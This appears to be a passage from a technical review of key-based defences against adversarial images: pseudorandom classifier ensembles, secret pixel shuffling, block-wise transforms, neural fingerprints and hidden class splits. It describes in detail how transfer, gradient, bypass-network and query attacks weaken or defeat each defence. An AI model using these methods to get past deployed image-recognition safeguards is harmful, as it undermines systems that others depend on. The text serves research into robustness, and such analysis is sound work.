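With ten classes and random strings, each p_i is 68.75%. Ten members would all accept a picture with probability 0.3125¹⁰, or about 9 in a million. The experiments used one to five members, mostly three. Three members would all accept a picture with probability 3.1%, or 0.03% if the system also required them to name the same class.

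Independence is the weak point. For one finished picture, made by an attacker who has learned nothing about the members, the formula is correct as long as p_i is the chance of refusal for that particular picture. It is wrong if p_i is an average over many pictures, because some pictures transfer well and pass nearly every member. Suppose that 5% of altered pictures pass any given member with probability 99%, and the rest with probability 27.7%. The average is still 31.25%, but adding members now achieves much less:

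| Members | All accept, random strings | All accept, 5% transfer well | Ordinary pictures refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.25% | 31.25% | 2% |
| 3 | 3.1% | 6.9% | 5.9% |
| 5 | 0.3% | 4.9% | 9.6% |
| 10 | 0.0009% | 4.5% | 18.3% |

The last column applies the same formula to false alarms, assuming that each member independently refuses 2% of ordinary pictures. Real members would probably refuse some of the same pictures, so the increase in false alarms would be smaller. Zhu and colleagues report that accuracy on ordinary pictures falls as the ensemble grows.

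An attacker can also select the pictures that transfer well, without the defender's keys or any queries. He trains ten members with his own keys, makes many altered pictures on an ordinary network and keeps those that all ten accept. In the example, nearly all of these would belong to the 5%, and each would have about a 90% chance of passing the defender's ten members.

There is some evidence that such pictures exist. In *A cryptographic approach to black box adversarial machine learning*, Shi, Hsu and Bishop (2019) trained 40 classifiers on CIFAR-10, each on a different random split of the ten classes into two groups. They then altered pictures using an ordinary ten-class network. Many pictures altered towards "frog" changed the answers of most classifiers that placed frogs in the opposite group from the original class. Shi and colleagues suggest that each network had learned a kind of frog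 detector, whichever classes were grouped with frogs.

#### Results with and without the keys

Zhu and colleagues give the attacker the weights and the label strings, and test him with and without the keys. Without the keys, he makes up a key, scrambles the picture with it and runs 100 steps of PGD or a Carlini-Wagner attack on the scrambled numbers. He then gives each pixel the permitted brightness whose code is closest to the result. With the keys, he follows the same steps but uses the true keys.

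Against three members on MNIST, the undetected success rate was 0% without the keys. With the keys, it rose to 1.7% for Carlini-Wagner and stayed at 0% for PGD. On CIFAR-100, the success rate for Carlini-Wagner rose from 1.91% without the keys to 1.95% with them, and the rate for PGD rose more.

These rates are low, but the difference between them is suspiciously small. If the keys protected the system, an attacker who had them should succeed much more often. Either the network is hard to fool even without a secret, which would be remarkable without adversarial training, or the attack makes poor use of the keys.

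The second explanation is more likely. Suppose the attack wants to move a pixel's code φ(v) by δ. Choosing the brightness u with the closest code means minimising

‖φ(u) − φ(v) − δ‖² = ‖φ(u) − φ(v)‖² − 2δ·(φ(u) − φ(v)) + ‖δ‖².

The middle term rewards a change in the direction the attacker wants. The first term only measures how far apart the two codes are, and it is zero if the pixel does not change. For two random codes of 32 numbers between 0 and 1, the first term averages about 5.3. If δ moves each number by 0.1, the middle term typically adds at most about 2.1, even when every number moves the right way. The attack therefore usually leaves the pixel unchanged. Consistent with this, Zhu and colleagues found that their PGD attack changed about 90% of the scrambled bytes but produced pictures almost identical to the originals.

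Forcing the altered pixels to change and correcting the picture after every step both brought little improvement. Both versions still choose the closest code. An attacker with the keys could instead drop the first term and pick the brightness with the largest δ·(φ(u) − φ(v)), where δ is the direction that most reduces the attacker's loss. With a limit of 8/255, the attacker would compare at most 17 values for each pixel.

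The rates also understate how many pictures are vulnerable, because each picture counts once for every target. CIFAR-100 has 99 wrong labels per picture, so a rate of 1.95% means about 1.9 successes per picture on average, and every picture could be vulnerable for at least one target. Some of the successes may be ordinary mistakes, since the random sample of test pictures could include ones the system already got wrong.

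An attacker can also ignore the keys. Zhu and colleagues made adversarial examples on ordinary networks and sent them to the defended system, which caught all of them on four datasets, but on CIFAR-10, 2.1% of the PGD examples got through. When the attacker instead used networks with the defender's label strings but no scrambling, the share that got through on a traffic-sign dataset rose from 0% to about 2%.

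They also ran HopSkipJump, an attack that uses only the labels a system returns, with up to 10,000 queries per picture. The key did not prevent the attack, but the attack generally needed larger changes to the picture than it did against other detectors.

#### What the theorem covers

Zhu and colleagues prove that an attacker who works on the scrambled numbers gains only a negligible advantage in finding an adversarial picture. A brightness is one byte, with 256 possible values, but its code is 32 bytes long, so a randomly chosen code corresponds to some brightness with probability 2⁻²⁴⁸. A gradient attack will therefore almost never end at a point that corresponds to a real picture, and the proof treats any other point as useless to the attacker.

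An attacker can still use a point that is not itself a picture to find which way to change a picture. With the key, the attacker can try the few brightness values that the limit allows and keep those that help. The counting argument is the same whether or not the attacker has the key, so it is not evidence that keeping the key secret protects the system. It also does not apply to transfer or query attacks, which change the pixels directly.

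A similar objection applies to their argument against Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, which replaces a troublesome component with a simpler one when computing gradients. They tried to replace the scrambling with polynomials that pass through all 256 values exactly, and got gradients between 10⁻²⁰⁰ and 10²⁰⁰. But the method does not need an exact replacement, and a polynomial that jumps between random values is an especially poor choice.

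### Scrambling the picture with a key

Keyed preprocessing is older than pseudorandom classifiers. In *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks*, Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy (2018) shuffle the pixels of every image in a secret order before a convolutional network classifies it. Their attacker knows the design and the training data and sees the labels, but does not know the key or see any values inside the system. They want each classifier to have its own key, for instance one per self-driving car. Replacing a leaked key means retraining that car's network.

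They tested 1,000 pictures each from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures. The table gives the share that each network labelled wrongly:

| Dataset and attack | Ordinary network, altered pictures | Keyed network, altered pictures | Keyed network, ordinary pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Carlini-Wagner (L₂) | 100% | 8.6% | 3.0% |
| MNIST, FGSM | 92.1% | 18.0% | 1.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST, Carlini-Wagner (L₂) | 100% | 12.1% | 11.5% |
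| Fashion-MNIST, FGSM | 60.6% | 27.5% | 11.2% |

FGSM did more damage to the keyed networks than the much stronger Carlini-Wagner attack. This would be expected if Taran and colleagues made the adversarial images on the ordinary networks and then sent them to the keyed ones, because Carlini-Wagner makes smaller changes and the smallest changes transfer worst. The results therefore seem to describe an attacker who does not allow for the shuffling. An attacker could allow for it by shuffling the images he gives his own substitute network in some other order.

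Shuffling a whole picture also destroys the local patterns that convolutional networks rely on. AprilPyone and Kiya (2020), in *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense*, note that this sharply reduces accuracy on CIFAR-10. They instead divide the picture into small blocks, leave the blocks in place and change only the pixels inside each one. The key determines how the system shuffles the pixels, flips their bits or encrypts their values.

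With encrypted blocks of 4 by 4 pixels, the keyed network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 92.30% on ordinary pictures and 91.48% under a PGD attack limited to 8/255. An undefended network reached 95.45% on ordinary pictures. On ImageNet, the keyed network's accuracy was 72.18% on ordinary pictures and 71.43% under attack. If correct, these results would be far better than anything adversarial training has achieved, but the PGD attacker had the weights and used a key of his own instead of the secret one.

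AprilPyone and Kiya argue that their key satisfies both of the conditions set by Carlini and colleagues, because the defender can replace it by retraining and the attacker cannot extract it from the data or the model. However, replacing the key is not easy if it means retraining an ImageNet network. *Ensemble of Models Trained by Key-based Transformed Images for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) also points out that black-box attacks on a block-wise keyed model do not need the key, and proposes a vote among several keyed models.

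#### Learning a way round the key

An attacker with the weights may not need to extract the key either. Rusu, Calian and colleagues (2022), in *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations*, introduce an attack called Parametric Bypass Approximation. The attacker has the classifier's weights and training data but not the key. He puts a small trainable network h where the secret transformation would be, keeps the classifier f fixed, and chooses the parameters of h to minimise

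average of J( f(h(x)), y ) over the training pictures,

where J is the cross-entropy loss. The classifier learned to read scrambled pictures, so its weights guide h towards something it can read. The combination then labels new pictures almost as well as the defended system does, and the attacker can compute its gradients all the way back to the pixels. He attacks the combination and sends the resulting picture to the real system.

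Rusu and colleagues report that this attack defeats the block-wise shuffling of AprilPyone and Kiya. Taran and colleagues had argued that an attacker could not train such a bypass, but they assumed that the attacker has no access to anything inside the system, so this attack falls outside their assumptions.

The attack should suit pseudorandom classifiers fairly well. Their key only selects a list of 256 codes of 32 numbers each, so h needs to learn at most 8,192 numbers for each member, and these need not match the true ones. The attack does not need an approximate inverse of the keyed function, which Zhu and colleagues argue nobody can learn. They do not report trying this attack.

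Rusu and colleagues also propose a keyed defence. For each picture, the system trains a tiny network to reproduce the colour at every position, and passes values from that network's middle layer to the classifier. A secret 64-bit number sets the tiny network's starting weights and the order of training. Parametric Bypass Approximation found more adversarial examples against this defence than the other attacks did, but the defence still hindered it. Rusu and colleagues do not claim that the classifier is robust. Work on keyed preprocessing has continued, for example in *Efficient Key-Based Adversarial Defense for ImageNet by Using Pre-trained Model* (2023).

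### Secret fingerprints

A defender can also use a secret test on each picture. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples using Neural Fingerprinting*, Dathathri, Zheng and colleagues (2018) choose a set of small random changes to the input and, for each class, the change in the output that should follow. They train the network to respond this way around genuine pictures. To test a picture, the system applies the secret changes and measures how far the responses are from the expected ones. It accepts the picture if the average mismatch is small enough for at least one class, even if the network predicts a different class.

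The detector's AUC on CIFAR-10 was between 98.87% and 99.96% against attackers who had the weights but ignored the fingerprints. Dathathri and colleagues then tried an attacker who knew how the defender draws the fingerprints but not which ones he drew. This attacker repeatedly drew new sets and minimised the average mismatch, but the detector still had an AUC of 100% on 100 pictures. An attacker without the weights did slightly better by training three substitute models with his own fingerprints. About 55% of his examples transferred, and the detector's AUC on these was 94.72%.

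When the attacker also had the fingerprints, standard attacks with a two-part loss seemed to fail, leaving the detector's AUC above 97% on CIFAR-10. Dathathri and colleagues found that the two parts of the loss oscillated, so that progress on one undid progress on the other. They rescaled both parts at every step to keep them in balance. The new attack reduced the AUC to about 50%, no better than guessing, with pixel changes of at most 0.031. The two-part attack on Wang and colleagues' gradient lock unit may have failed for the same reason.

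The fingerprints must therefore stay secret, but the weights might reveal them. Training makes the network respond to each secret change in nearly the same way for every picture of a class, so an attacker could look for small changes that produce such consistent responses. It is unclear whether he would find the right ones, because the network may respond consistently to many other changes.

### Hidden class splits

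Shi and colleagues build a complete classifier from random splits like those in their frog experiment. The defender trains M two-way classifiers, each on a different secret split of the classes, so every class has a string of M bits, one for each split. The system returns the class whose string is closest to the M answers, or abstains if more than about a fraction r of the bits disagree. This method resembles the multi-bit labels of pseudorandom classifiers, but it uses a separate network for each bit and does not scramble the picture.

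Their security argument takes transfer into account. Suppose an attacker wants to change a dog into a cat, and his alteration changes the answer of a random classifier that separates the two classes with probability 1 − δ. In about half of the splits, dogs and cats are in the same group and he has nothing to change. In the other half, he fails with probability δ. On average, at least a fraction δ/2 of the bits will be wrong for "cat", and the system accepts the picture only if this fraction is below r. When δ/2 is greater than r, the chance of success for a given target is at most

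exp( −2M(δ/2 − r)² ).

With r = 0.1 and δ = 0.4, the bound is 1.8% for 200 classifiers and 0.005% for 500. But if the alteration works on 80% or more of the relevant splits, δ/2 is no greater than r, and the bound gives no guarantee however many classifiers the defender adds. Many of the pictures altered towards "frog" may well fall in this range. Lowering r would help, but r has to exceed the error rate of the individual classifiers, or the system will abstain on too many ordinary pictures. This is also why Shi and colleagues consider the design incompatible with adversarial training, which makes each classifier less accurate.

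The proof assumes that no alteration works on nearly all splits, and it allows queries only if the attacker chooses all of them before seeing any reply. Shi and colleagues also tested an attacker who trains a substitute over ten rounds of queries, and found that the defence resisted well on MNIST and CIFAR-10 when r was small. But the substitute was a simple two-layer network, and the attacker used FGSM on it. They explicitly exclude attacks that make tens of thousands of queries and choose each one based on earlier replies. The search by acceptances and refusals described earlier is such an attack, and it does not require the attacker to learn any of the splits.
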